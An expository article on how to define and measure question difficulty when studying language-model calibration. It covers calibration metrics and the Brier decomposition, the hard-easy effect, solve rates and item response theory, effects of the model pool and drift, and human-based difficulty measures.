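# Defining and measuring question difficulty for studies of model calibration

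## What it means to say that calibration worsens with difficulty

Calibration is the agreement between how sure an answerer is and how often the answerer is right. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if rain falls on about 70 percent of the days for which she gives a 70 percent chance of rain. Researchers apply the same test to language models. They ask a model hundreds of questions, record its estimate of the probability that each answer is correct, and compare those estimates with how often the answers are correct. Many studies then sort the questions from easy to hard and report that the agreement gets worse as the questions get harder. Whether this finding holds depends first on how the researchers measured the agreement, and then on what they counted as hard.

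### Confidence and three ways of scoring it

Confidence here means the probability a model gives that its answer is correct, whether in words, in numbers or through the probabilities it assigns to tokens (the words and word fragments it produces). The focal model is the one whose confidence a study examines.

The simplest score is the calibration gap, mean confidence minus the share of correct answers. Write $p_i$ for the confidence in answer $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if that answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Over $n$ answers,

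$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i p_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i y_i .$$

A positive gap (confidence minus accuracy) means overconfidence. *Probability Judgment Accuracy* (Yates, Zhu and colleagues, 1989) cites a 1977 experiment in which people were on average 72.4 percent sure of their answers to general-knowledge questions and got 63.8 percent of them right, a gap of +8.6 points. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap for eleven language models, with 88 percent confidence and 79 percent accuracy.

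A person can be miscalibrated at every level of confidence they use and still have a gap of zero between mean confidence and accuracy. In *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, Plous imagines someone who is 60 percent sure of half their answers and 100 percent sure of the other half, and who gets 80 percent right in both halves. Mean confidence and accuracy are both 80 percent, but the person is underconfident in the first half and overconfident in the second.

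Expected calibration error (ECE) catches this. It sorts the answers into $K$ groups, or bins, of similar confidence, takes the absolute difference between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the differences, weighting each bin by its number of answers $n_k$:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\,\bigl|\text{conf}_k - \text{acc}_k\bigr| .$$

For the ten answers, ECE is half of |0.6 − 0.8| plus half of |1.0 − 0.8|, or 0.2. Because ECE uses absolute values, it doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. A model can also get a perfect score by always giving its average accuracy as its confidence. As *CALIBER* (2026) points out, such a model looks well calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify which answers are wrong.

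The Brier score skips the bins and averages the squared difference between confidence and outcome:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2 .$$

In the example, each correct answer at 0.6 confidence adds 0.16 and the wrong one adds 0.36. At 1.0 confidence, the correct answers add nothing and the wrong one adds 1. The total is 2.0 over ten answers, so the Brier score is 0.20.

How researchers elicit confidence can matter as much as how they score it. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) presented models with each of the four options of multiple-choice exam questions and elicited confidence in three ways. For the chat version of Llama 3.1 (70B), an open model from Meta, ECE was 0.11 when they read off the probability of the word "true", 0.41 when they asked for a percentage and 0.45 when they asked for a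 phrase between "very low" and "very high". So a calibration result describes a model's confidence as elicited by a particular method.

### Why the Brier score moves when calibration does not

The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the Brier score is a sum of three quantities, only one of which is calibration. The algebra is short, and *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) sets it out. Suppose a share $w_k$ of the answers all have confidence $p_k$, and a share $q_k$ of those are correct. Their mean squared error is

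$$q_k(1-p_k)^2 + (1-q_k)p_k^2 = (p_k-q_k)^2 + q_k(1-q_k).$$

Averaging over the groups, and writing $\bar y$ for overall accuracy, gives

$$\text{Brier} = C - R + B,$$

where $C = \sum_k w_k(p_k-q_k)^2$ is the calibration term, $R = \sum_k w_k(\bar y-q_k)^2$ is the resolution, and $B = \bar y(1-\bar y)$ is the base rate term.

The calibration term, which many papers call "reliability", is ECE with squares in place of absolute values. Resolution measures how well confidence levels separate right answers from wrong ones, and it lowers the score. The base rate term depends only on accuracy. For the ten answers, the three terms are 0.04, 0 and 0.16, in that order, which gives the 0.20 found above.

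Suppose a model has perfect calibration and no resolution. On an easy set, it gets 90 percent of questions right and always gives a confidence of 0.9, so its Brier score is 0.09. On a harder set, it gets 60 percent right and always gives 0.6, so its score is 0.24, nearly three times as high, although its calibration is unchanged. On four-option questions so hard that the model can only guess, with confidence 0.25, the score falls to 0.1875. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) uses 0.1875 as its baseline for calibrated guessing, and also describes lower Brier scores as better calibration. That description is reliable only when accuracy and resolution stay fixed, and studies of difficulty deliberately vary accuracy.

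*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) treats the base rate term as comparable only within one model and one dataset. Easy and hard strata (groups of questions of similar difficulty) from the same benchmark count as separate datasets for this purpose. Some researchers instead report a skill score, the proportional improvement over a forecaster who always gives the base rate, as *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) does. In Murphy's terms, this is resolution minus calibration error, divided by the base rate term. The skill score corrects for how well a forecaster could do by giving the base rate alone, but it still combines resolution and calibration.

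A difference in resolution alone can make ECE and the Brier score rank two models in opposite orders. In another experiment, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues scored the probabilities of all four options, exactly one of them correct, which fixes the base rate at one quarter for every model. Llama 3.1 (8B) without chat training had an ECE of 0.066 and a Brier score of 0.171. Google's Gemma 3 (27B), also without chat training, had a worse ECE, 0.103, but a better Brier score, 0.142. Because the base rates are equal, the reversal almost certainly comes from resolution.

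The three-way split is exact only if all the answers in a bin share the same confidence. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* reports a leftover of 0.003 to 0.006 for confidence that models state in words or numbers. This is small, but it matters if the difference between two strata is the same size.

### The hard-easy effect

In 1977 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff reported that people are most overconfident on hard sets of questions, less overconfident on easier ones, and underconfident on very easy ones, a pattern called the hard-easy effect. Their subjects chose between two answers and gave a probability from 0.5 to 1 that their choice was right. According to Plous, subjects who judged whether children's drawings came from Europe or Asia were right 53 percent of the time and 68 percent confident. Subjects who predicted whether stocks would rise or fall were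 right 47 percent of the time and 65 percent confident.

Mean confidence fell as questions got harder, but by less than accuracy did. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) reviews the same programme of experiments. Across 16 experiments and sub-experiments, accuracy ranged from 43 to 92 percent, while mean confidence ranged only from 65 to 86 percent. To check whether the effect came from selecting hard and easy subsets from one long test, the researchers gave a separate hard test to 48 new people and a separate easy test to 45 others. The calibration curves were essentially the same as those from the subsets.

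The original estimate was that overconfidence gave way to underconfidence when about 80 percent of answers were correct, and Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) repeat this figure in *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?* Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, put the crossover nearer 75 percent and argue that much of the effect is a statistical artefact.

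In the hard-easy effect, the signed gap between confidence and accuracy rises steadily from easy questions to hard ones, but its distance from zero first shrinks and then grows. The effect is therefore not strictly the same as calibration worsening with difficulty. For example, calibration should improve between questions that people get 92 percent right and questions that they get 80 percent right. A study that plots only ECE will show a U-shaped curve and may miss the steady rise in the signed gap.

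Michael and colleagues also found this effect in language models. Researchers study it there because they want to know whether to trust a model's confidence when nobody can check its answer. Scoring confidence requires an outside source of truth, as *Position* (2026) notes, so researchers measure calibration on questions that can be checked and extrapolate to the rest. If the gap between confidence and accuracy widens as the checkable questions get harder, that is a reason to discount a model's confidence on an unsolved problem, provided the unsolved problem is harder on the same scale.

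### Four properties of a question

Readers can easily accept that proviso without noticing it, because hard questions also tend to be obscure, badly worded or impossible to verify. But these properties are separate, and each question below is extreme in only one of them.

| Question | Extreme in | Ordinary in the rest |
|---|---|---|
| What is the hundredth decimal digit of pi? | Difficulty: few people can give it from memory | The digits are all over the web, there is one answer (9), and a computer confirms it |
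| A blenkit is a kind of torvash, and every torvash is green. What colour is a blenkit? | Lack of familiarity: the words are made up | A child can answer, and logic settles it |
| Who was president of the United States in 1963? | Ambiguity: Kennedy until 22 November, Johnson afterwards | Both names are famous, and the dates are on record |
| Did Shakespeare sneeze in 1600? | No way to check: nobody wrote it down | The man is famous, the question is clear, and "yes" is almost certainly right |

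Familiarity is how often the entities or facts in a question and its candidate answers occur in text like the model's training data. A question is ambiguous if it has more than one reasonable reading or more than one acceptable answer. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that more training on a topic, or access to documents about it, can reduce a model's uncertainty about unfamiliar matters, but even a perfect model cannot settle on one definitive answer to an ambiguous question, because the question doesn't contain the information needed to do so.

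Experimenters have long confounded difficulty with familiarity. In 1974 the psychologist Gordon Pitz gave 38 students hard items about the populations of countries and easy items about the grades they would get in his course. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff later described this difficulty scale as based on the students' presumed familiarity with the topics. Pitz's two calibration curves differed, but the design makes it impossible to tell whether difficulty or familiarity caused the difference.

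Checkability differs from the others because it determines whether calibration can be measured at all. Without a value for $y_i$, the gap, ECE and Brier score can't be computed. The sneeze question also shows where extrapolating from checkable questions can go wrong. A question can be impossible to check and still be easy, and calibration on the hardest questions in a benchmark is no evidence of calibration on a question like that. Confidence also does little to make up for missing checks. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) treats the verifiability of a model's errors as a separate quality, and reports that hedging only the least confident answers improved it no more than hedging all of them.

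### Difficult for whom

"Difficult" has at least three meanings in this literature. A question can be difficult for a reference population, the people or models whose answers researchers use to estimate its difficulty. The usual measure is the solve rate, the share of that population who answer correctly, which Lichtenstein and Fischhoff used in 1977. A question can also be difficult for the focal model, meaning that the model gets it wrong on most of its repeated attempts. Finally, a question can be difficult for an answerer who makes the best use of all the information the question allows. Michael and colleagues use this last meaning for one of their tests, defining difficulty as 1 minus the optimal answer's chance of success.

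An old puzzle shows how the three differ. A car is behind one of three closed doors, and a contestant has picked door 1. The host knows where the car is and always opens an empty door from the other two, tossing a coin to choose if both are empty. He opens door 3. Which door hides the car?

In the Monty Hall problem, the best possible answerer switches to door 2 and is right two times in three, so the difficulty is 0.33. If 80 people in 100 stay with door 1, which is right one time in three, and 20 switch, their expected solve rate is 0.8 × 1/3 + 0.2 × 2/3 = 0.40, and the difficulty for this population is 0.60. For a focal model that always says door 1, the difficulty is 0.67. For a model that has learned to switch, it is 0.33, although neither the question nor the people have changed.

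None of the three numbers determines whether a model is calibrated. A model that always says door 1 with a confidence of one third is perfectly calibrated, even though door 1 is the worse choice.

Each meaning of difficulty has limits as a scale. Measuring difficulty for the best possible answerer requires known probabilities, and this difficulty is zero for every settled fact, so it can't be used to rank trivia questions. Difficulty for the focal model is nearly the same as its accuracy, which is already one of the two quantities compared in the calibration gap. For most ordinary benchmarks, that leaves difficulty for a reference population, but a population of people may rank questions quite differently from a population of models. Michael and colleagues point to evidence of tasks that are hard for people but easy for models, and of the reverse.

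### The claim a study has to make

The claim that calibration worsens with difficulty is therefore unfinished until someone fills in two blanks, the scale and the questions. In full it concerns a function,

$$G(d) = \text{mean confidence} - \text{accuracy, over questions of difficulty } d,$$

and it asserts that $G$ changes as $d$ increases, where $d$ comes from a stated measure and the questions come from a stated population. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, a 2026 study of confidence in African languages, gives an example of stating the scale. It keeps apart difficulty taken from a public leaderboard and difficulty taken from the other models in the study, and names which of the two a result rests on.

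The population of questions matters just as much. In their 1980 experiment, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave 500 general-knowledge items to untrained people, people with earlier training in calibration, and researchers who studied the subject. The trained group had the best calibration scores. But Lichtenstein and Fischhoff also estimated that the gap between confidence and accuracy would vanish at about 78 percent accuracy for the untrained group, 63 percent for the trained group and 58 percent for the researchers. Because the trained group had scored about 68 percent on the test, close to its estimated 63 percent, they suggested that perhaps its members were not better calibrated and had just been lucky in the difficulty of the test.

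## Computing difficulty from right and wrong answers: solve rates and item response theory

To measure difficulty for a reference population, researchers start with a table that has a row for each answerer and a column for each question, with a 1 for a correct answer and a 0 for a wrong one. The simplest difficulty score is the solve rate, the average of a question's column. A more elaborate score comes from a statistical model that also accounts for each answerer's ability.

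### The solve rate

If $k$ of $n$ answerers get a question right, then

$$\hat s = \frac{k}{n}, \qquad \text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{\hat s(1-\hat s)}{n}} .$$

If 2 of 8 answerers are correct, the solve rate is 0.25 and its standard error is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75/8}$, or about 0.15, treating the eight as a random sample from a larger population of answerers. The usual interval of two standard errors either side runs from −0.06 to 0.56, which includes impossible negative solve rates. Wilson's interval, which works better for small samples, runs from 0.07 to 0.59. The result is therefore compatible with a question that nearly everyone fails and with one that most answerers get right. A study that uses eight models to sort questions into easy, medium and hard will put many of them in the wrong stratum.

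The formula fails when nobody answers correctly, because it gives a standard error of zero. Wilson's upper limit for 0 correct out of 8 is 0.32. At a solve rate of 0.25, a standard error of 0.05 requires 75 answerers.

### The Rasch model and its extensions

A solve rate also mixes up the question with whoever happened to answer it. Half of a group of strong models may fail one question, and half of a group of weak models may fail a much easier one. Item response theory (IRT) tries to separate the two by giving each answerer an ability $\theta$ and each question a difficulty $b$ on the same scale. In the simplest version, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960,

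$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}} .$$

An answerer whose ability equals the question's difficulty has an even chance of answering correctly. With ability 1 and difficulty 2, the chance is $1/(1+e^{1})$, or 0.27. Each extra unit of difficulty divides the odds of success by about 2.7.

The two-parameter model multiplies the difference by a discrimination $a$, which sets how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. In the example, the chance of 0.27 falls to 0.12 with $a=2$ and rises to 0.38 with $a=0.5$. When discrimination is low, the curve is nearly flat, so, as *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) notes, even some very able models fail the question.

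When questions differ in discrimination, which one is harder can depend on the answerer's ability. If one question has $b=0$ and $a=0.5$ and another has $b=0.5$ and $a=2$, a weak answerer with ability −1 has a 38 percent chance of answering the first correctly and a 5 percent chance on the second. A strong answerer with ability 2 has a 73 percent chance on the first and a 95 percent chance on the second, so neither question is harder for everyone. A researcher who uses the two-parameter model would do better to sort questions by the predicted chance of success at a stated ability than by $b$ alone.

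The three-parameter model adds a floor $c$ for guessing:

$$P(\text{correct}) = c + \frac{1-c}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}} .$$

On a four-option question with $c=0.25$ and $a=1$, the answerer with ability 1 facing difficulty 2 now succeeds with probability $0.25 + 0.75\times 0.27$, or 0.45. The Rasch model, which has no floor, would convert that 0.45 to a difficulty of about 1.2 instead of 2. If a study mixes multiple-choice and open questions and uses a model without a floor, the multiple-choice questions will look easier than they are.

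Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, fitted the competing item response models to results from eight safety benchmarks that they had run on up to 192 language models, counting a safe or truthful response as correct. Statistical tests rejected the Rasch assumption of equal discrimination on all eight, which is a good reason to be wary of the Rasch model. Adding a guessing term improved one standard measure of fit on only one benchmark, and a stricter measure never favoured a model with more than two parameters per question. The result on guessing probably doesn't carry over to multiple-choice exams, since the language models were writing replies, often refusals, rather than choosing from fixed options. Fixing $c$ at 0.25 for four-option questions requires no extra data, whereas estimating it separately for every question requires many weak answerers.

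### Fitting the model

In the response table, a cell for a question that an answerer never saw must stay empty, because a 0 would count as a failure. A column of all 1s or all 0s gives no finite difficulty estimate. If every model fails a question, for example, raising its estimated difficulty always improves the fit, so the estimate grows without limit. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a standard IRT program returned no results on its larger simulated tables, and names near-constant columns as one possible cause.

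Most researchers therefore delete such questions. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, dropped 8 percent of about 21,000 questions because every generative model gave the same answer. This is harmless in a benchmark audit, but in a calibration study the questions that nobody solved may be the most interesting, and deleting them removes the hard end of the scale. It is better to keep them as a separate stratum, labelled as harder than the pool can measure, and to check their answer keys.

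The researcher next has to choose a zero point for the scale, because the Rasch formula uses only the difference $\theta - b$, and adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty changes no prediction. Researchers usually set the average ability or the average difficulty to zero. The two-parameter model also needs a unit, because stretching the scale and shrinking every $a$ to match leaves the predictions unchanged. Land and Bikel push the models' abilities towards a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A difficulty of 1.3 on that scale means only that the question is 1.3 standard deviations above the average ability of the models in that pool.

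The estimated abilities and difficulties are then the values that make the observed table most probable. One common method adjusts the abilities while holding the difficulties fixed, then adjusts the difficulties while holding the abilities fixed, and repeats until the estimates barely change. Below is an example of one of these steps, with a single question and four answerers of known ability.

| Ability | Predicted chance if difficulty is 0.5 | Pattern A | Pattern B |
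|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.18 | wrong | right |
| 0 | 0.38 | wrong | right |
| 1 | 0.62 | right | wrong |
| 2 | 0.82 | right | wrong |

The best Rasch difficulty is the one at which the predicted number of correct answers equals the actual number. Two of the four answers are correct, and the predicted chances add up to 2 when $b=0.5$, so the estimate is 0.5. Both patterns give this estimate because Rasch difficulty depends on how many answerers succeeded, not on which ones.

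The standard error of the difficulty is $1/\sqrt{\sum P(1-P)}$, here about 1.1, which is too wide to be useful. An answerer reduces this error most when $P$ is near one half. With a hundred answerers, the standard error is 0.2 if each has a 50 percent chance of answering correctly, but 0.46 if each has a 5 percent chance. Difficulty scores are therefore least certain for very easy and very hard questions, where they matter most to calibration studies.

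Adding answerers improves the estimates of question parameters much more than adding questions, which hardly helps. In simulations in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026), the standard errors of these parameters shrank with the square root of the number of distinct models. Takayama and Shimizu add that asking the same model again may reduce noise in its results but doesn't create another answerer. A few dozen models can be too few for two-parameter IRT. When *Latency-Response Theory Model* (2025) fitted 100 mathematics questions using 50 of its 140 models, the ordinary IRT estimates of difficulty and discrimination were unusable.

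When the pool of models is small, some discrimination estimates are also high by chance. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves, fitted each half separately, and picked the 25 questions with the highest discrimination in one half. On AdvBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, those questions kept only 28 percent of their discrimination in the other half. Adding a prior that pulls extreme estimates towards typical values raised this to 68 percent. Studies that fit a few hundred models or fewer should use such a prior and repeat this check.

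When few models are available, using token probabilities from some of them can partly make up for the small number. Takayama and Shimizu ran simulations that started with 100 models scored right or wrong. Adding 50 models that reported the probability of the correct option did slightly better than adding another 100 scored right or wrong. The simulations assumed that the average probability equals the average accuracy, but in the real records Takayama and Shimizu analysed, the average probability was systematically lower.

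### Checking the fit

Fit statistics depend on which answerers succeeded, which the difficulty estimate ignores. Outfit is the average over answerers of $(x-P)^2/[P(1-P)]$, where $x$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $P$ is the predicted chance of a right answer. It should be near 1. In the table, it is 0.41 for pattern A, where the strong answerers succeeded, and 3.1 for pattern B, where only the weak ones did. A related statistic, infit, gives less weight to answerers whose ability is far above or below the question's difficulty.

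Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Confidence Alignment for LLM Self-Assessment*, applied both to 100 medical questions. Ninety questions fell within their acceptable range of 0.5 to 1.5 and the other ten stayed below 2.0, so the researchers kept all 100. This is decent evidence that the Rasch curve has roughly the right shape, but it doesn't show that the answerers were independent, and in this pool they were not.

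Another check is whether the difficulty scores predict the accuracy of models that were not used to estimate them. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, used public leaderboard results to estimate Rasch difficulties for six benchmarks, with between 4,354 and 5,870 models per benchmark. They divided each benchmark into ten equal bins by difficulty and tested Qwen3 models, which had not been used in the estimates. Accuracy fell consistently from the easiest bin to the hardest.

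Pattern B is an extreme case of negative discrimination, in which weak answerers do better than strong ones. The most likely reason is a wrong answer key. Strong models give the true answer and are marked wrong, while weak models sometimes give the answer in the key. Ambiguous questions can produce the same pattern. Land and Bikel used this idea to build an error detector. For each question, they tested whether the responses fit better if stronger models are more likely to match the key or less likely. Of the 200 questions with the strongest evidence for "less likely", 95 percent had wrong labels, according to a panel of strong models.

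Many programs force discrimination to be positive, which hides the warning. The faulty question then gets a discrimination near zero or an extreme difficulty. The Rasch model doesn't estimate discrimination, so under it the question just appears hard. In *What Makes Something Hard(er)?*, Cui, Debelak and colleagues (2026) found that questions with flawed reference answers in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, were about 3.7 units harder than the rest, which lowers the odds of a correct answer by a factor of about 40. A simple precaution is to correlate success on each question with the answerers' accuracy on all the other questions, and to read every question with a negative correlation.

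### What the model adds to a solve rate

If every answerer attempted every question, the Rasch model ranks questions in the same order as their solve rates, because its difficulty estimate depends only on the number of correct answers. The model does change the spacing between questions, since a drop from 2 to 1 percent correct raises the estimated difficulty more than a drop from 51 to 50 percent. A study that only sorts questions into strata doesn't need this spacing and can use solve rates.

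The Rasch model improves on solve rates when different answerers saw different questions. Suppose models of ability 2 attempt question A, models of ability −1 attempt question B, and half of each group succeed. Both solve rates are 0.5, but the Rasch difficulties are 2 and −1. The Rasch model can correct for ability in this way only if something links the two groups, such as a set of questions that both attempted or some models that answered everything. Without a link, each group's scale has its own arbitrary zero point. Kordi and colleagues, for example, estimated difficulties for mathematics questions and logic puzzles in separate fits, so a score of 1 in each doesn't mean that the questions are equally hard.

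IRT also gives each difficulty estimate a standard error that accounts for how well the pool's abilities matched the question's difficulty. Both advantages depend on the assumptions that a single ability is enough to describe each answerer and that answerers' results are independent of one another once their abilities and the question's difficulty are known.

### Is one ability enough?

Under the models above, an answerer with higher ability is more likely to answer each question correctly. This doesn't hold for people across a broad range of subjects, but it might for language models. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) argues that a single ability may describe language models adequately because they all learn by predicting internet text, and that this shared training probably matters more than any later training.

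The evidence is mixed and varies by subject. Takayama and Shimizu examined MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, using records from more than 6,500 leaderboard entries. A single component accounted for 64 percent of the variation in which models got which questions right in high school psychology, compared with 26 percent in abstract algebra. In high school mathematics, 121 of the 270 questions had a discrimination of zero, so a model's ability did not predict its chance of answering them correctly. Difficulty scores for such questions carry little information. Most of these records come from a test in which models picked an option without working through the problem, and many models may have been guessing at the mathematics.

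Models also differ in ways unrelated to the subject being tested. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,348 models on 5,761 reasoning questions. Two variants of the same 7-billion-parameter Mistral model differed by only 17 correct answers overall. But on a task about humorous misspellings of names, one did about 30 percentage points better when the correct option was A, and the other did about 35 points better when it was C. In a separate experiment with 18 models, questions grouped by their correct answer more strongly when scoring used the option's letter than when it used the full text. Part of a question's measured difficulty can therefore come from the position of its correct answer, and shuffling the options for each model would remove some of this effect.

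On safety benchmarks, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that one factor fitted badly and explained 47 percent of the variation between models, while three factors explained 77 percent. Those benchmarks reward opposite behaviours, such as refusing harmful requests and not refusing harmless ones, so a poor fit is less surprising there than on factual questions. For ordinary benchmarks, a sensible compromise is to fit each subject separately and check how dominant the first component is before trusting the scores.

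### Answerers that are copies of one another

Public leaderboards supply thousands of models, but many are fine-tuned versions of a few base models and share their weaknesses. Takayama and Shimizu acknowledge that the entries in their own data are not all independently developed models. Chen and colleagues had a similar problem because they ran 20 models under five prompts each and treated the 100 combinations as separate examinees.

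Survey statisticians measure the damage with the design effect. If answerers come in groups of $m$, and their outcomes within a group have a correlation $\rho$ beyond what ability and difficulty explain, then $n$ answerers are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho} .$$

If that correlation were 0.5 between prompts, 100 examinees made from 20 models would provide about as much information as 33 independent examinees. Even at a correlation of 0.3, 1,000 leaderboard entries made from ten base models, with 100 copies each, would also be equivalent to only about 33. IRT programs calculate standard errors as if the correlation were zero, so the standard errors for the 1,000 entries would be too small by a factor of more than five.

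In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), a paper from a neighbouring field, five models classified software packages. The number of positive votes per package varied about three times as much as it would if the models were independent, which made the five equivalent to roughly 1.6 independent models. The calculation doesn't adjust for some packages being clearer cases than others, which also makes votes agree, so 1.6 is probably too low as a measure of how independent the models are.

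Too much agreement among models distorts the difficulty scores as well as their standard errors. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) fitted a one-ability IRT model to OpenAI's models alone, and many questions came out either very easy or very hard. As they added other developers' models, the difficulties spread out more evenly. The first fit had attributed the OpenAI models' shared successes and failures to the questions.

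This makes the problem hard to detect from inside the pool. One check is whether models still agree after the fit has accounted for ability and difficulty. Jo and colleagues found almost no leftover agreement among the OpenAI models when those were the only models in the pool, and more as the pool became more varied. Finding little leftover agreement is therefore least reassuring when the models are most alike.

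Choosing the pool of models carefully is better protection. Land and Bikel selected 114 models so that no two had right-and-wrong patterns correlated at 0.8 or above. A researcher can also keep only one model derived from each base model, or calculate standard errors by repeatedly resampling whole families instead of single models. If one model was run with several prompts, it is best to average the results into a single row.

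### How much the score depends on the pool

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *EIP*, tested the effect of pool composition directly. Their method, also known as RankLLM, is a relative of the algorithm that Google used to rank web pages. Each model has a competence $\pi_m$ and each question a difficulty $\pi_q$, with

$$\pi_m \propto \sum_{q\ \text{solved by}\ m} \frac{\pi_q}{S(q)}, \qquad \pi_q \propto \sum_{m\ \text{failing}\ q} \frac{\pi_m}{F(m)},$$

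where $S(q)$ is the number of models that solved the question and $F(m)$ the number of questions the model failed. A failure by a competent model that rarely fails adds a lot to a question's difficulty, and a failure by a weak model adds little. The calculation repeats the two steps, with a small correction that guarantees a stable answer, until the scores stop changing.

The researchers ran 30 models on 35,550 questions from six benchmarks. They then showed 70 pairs of questions to 20 people, including two of the researchers, and asked which question in each pair was harder. Difficulty scores based on all 30 models matched the majority's choice on 90 percent of the pairs. Scores based on smaller pools of similar-sized models matched it on 38.6 to 64.3 percent, depending on the pool.

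If a pool of models solves both questions in a pair, or fails both, we can't tell from its answers which question is harder. With the pool of large models, 58 percent of the questions were scored as overly easy. With the pools of small and medium models, more than 30 percent were scored as impossible in each case. With the mixed pool, less than 3 percent were scored at either extreme.

The size of the difference is less reliable than its direction. The mixed pool was also the biggest (by published size, 20 of the 30 models were small and only five were medium), so the comparison changes the number of models as well as their mix of sizes. Agreement by chance would be about 50 percent, so 38.6 percent suggests that ties counted as disagreements.

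Counting wrong answers agreed with the human majority on 62.9 percent of pairs, while the Rasch model, a form of IRT, agreed on 50 percent. When every respondent answers every question, the two methods should produce the same ranking, so the gap probably comes from the fitting or the treatment of ties and shouldn't count against IRT in general. Agreement with people is also only one standard for difficulty scores.

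In other results, difficulty scores look very stable. When Zhang and colleagues removed 15 of the 30 models at random, the ranking of the questions still correlated at 0.94 with the original. *RIDE* (2025) added up to five models to a pool of 35 and found that the difficulty ranking of 2,000 questions barely changed. These findings don't contradict the earlier ones, because random removal roughly preserves the mix of strong and weak models, and five more models can't change the scores much when the pool already has 35. They show that a varied pool need not be enormous, but not what happens when the kind of model changes.

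For a calibration study, the pool should include models both weaker and stronger than the questions require, from as many developers as possible. It should exclude the focal model, and the report should list the models used.

### Drift as models improve

Difficulty scores can change with each generation of models, partly for arithmetic reasons. Suppose a question has difficulty 1 on a scale where the average model has ability 0 and solves it 27 percent of the time. In a later pool of models, the average ability on that scale is 2, and the average model solves the question 73 percent of the time. If a researcher fits the new pool alone and again sets the average ability to 0, the question's difficulty becomes −1, even though its wording and its position relative to the other questions haven't changed. A "hard" stratum from 2024 and a "hard" stratum from 2026 can therefore contain very different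 questions, and comparing a model's calibration on the two would be meaningless.

Anchoring solves this part of the problem by keeping some of the old models in the new pool, or by holding the difficulties of some old questions fixed, so that both fits share a zero point. But anchoring assumes that all the questions became easier by the same amount. If new models have improved much more at mathematics than at recalling obscure facts, the questions' order of difficulty also changes, and shifting the zero point can't correct that.

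There is little direct evidence on how often this happens. Kordi and colleagues' older scores worked on the Qwen3 models, which is encouraging, but that result covers one model family and only the average accuracy in each bin. Those averages could still fall smoothly from easier to harder bins while many individual questions changed places. A stricter test would fit two generations of models separately on the same questions and compare each question's two difficulties. Questions that every new model solves would drop out of that comparison, as they do from any fit, so an old benchmark gradually loses the ability to rank its easiest questions.

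## Difficulty for people and how far it matches difficulty for models

Difficulty scores based on models' answers change as the models improve, so many researchers instead rank questions by how hard people find them. This sometimes requires no new data, because benchmarks often come with a school grade or competition level. But measures of human difficulty capture quite different things, and several poorly predict which questions language models get wrong.

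### Solve rates from exams and volunteers

The most direct measure of difficulty for people is the solve rate. Examination boards already collect the answers needed to calculate it, often in huge numbers. For example, *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (2026) uses questions from ENEM, Brazil's national secondary school exam, whose official IRT difficulties come from large-scale student results. With so many answers, sampling error is negligible, but the results describe only the people who sat the exam. Entrants to the American Invitational Mathematics Examination have already done well in an earlier contest, so their solve rates make its questions look easier than an ordinary class would find them.

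For a new benchmark, researchers have to recruit people themselves. Van Noord and Voors (2026) did this in *The Shared Word* for 200 Dutch puzzles, each with three clues that point to one word. For example, a football coach, a drink similar to eggnog and a lawyer give *advocaat*. Seven of the nine native speakers who volunteered divided the test between them, and the other two each answered all of it, so every puzzle had three answers. Of all the answers, 54 percent were correct.

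Three answers per puzzle are enough to show that the puzzles differ in difficulty, but not to measure each one well. If all 200 were equally hard, all three people would miss about 19 by chance, but all three missed 43. A standard reliability formula applied to the published counts gives a reliability of about 0.6, roughly the correlation to expect between these scores and scores from three other people. Raising it to 0.9 would take about 18 answers per puzzle, or 3,600 answers for a fairly small benchmark.

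Asking a language model to guess how students would do is much cheaper than testing them, but it doesn't work well. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) compared difficulty estimates from more than 20 models with human data in subjects including medicine and mathematics. The models' estimates converged with one another but did not match the human data. Larger models were not reliably better, and telling a model to imitate a student of a given proficiency did not solve the problem.

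Solve rates also require an answer key, so they cannot measure the difficulty of an unsolved problem.

### Time taken

Researchers can time people as they work or ask experts how long a question should take. Timing takes up skilled people's hours and requires an answer key or some other check to tell successful attempts from failed ones. Expert estimates take less time and need no answer key, but they may differ from how long people actually take.

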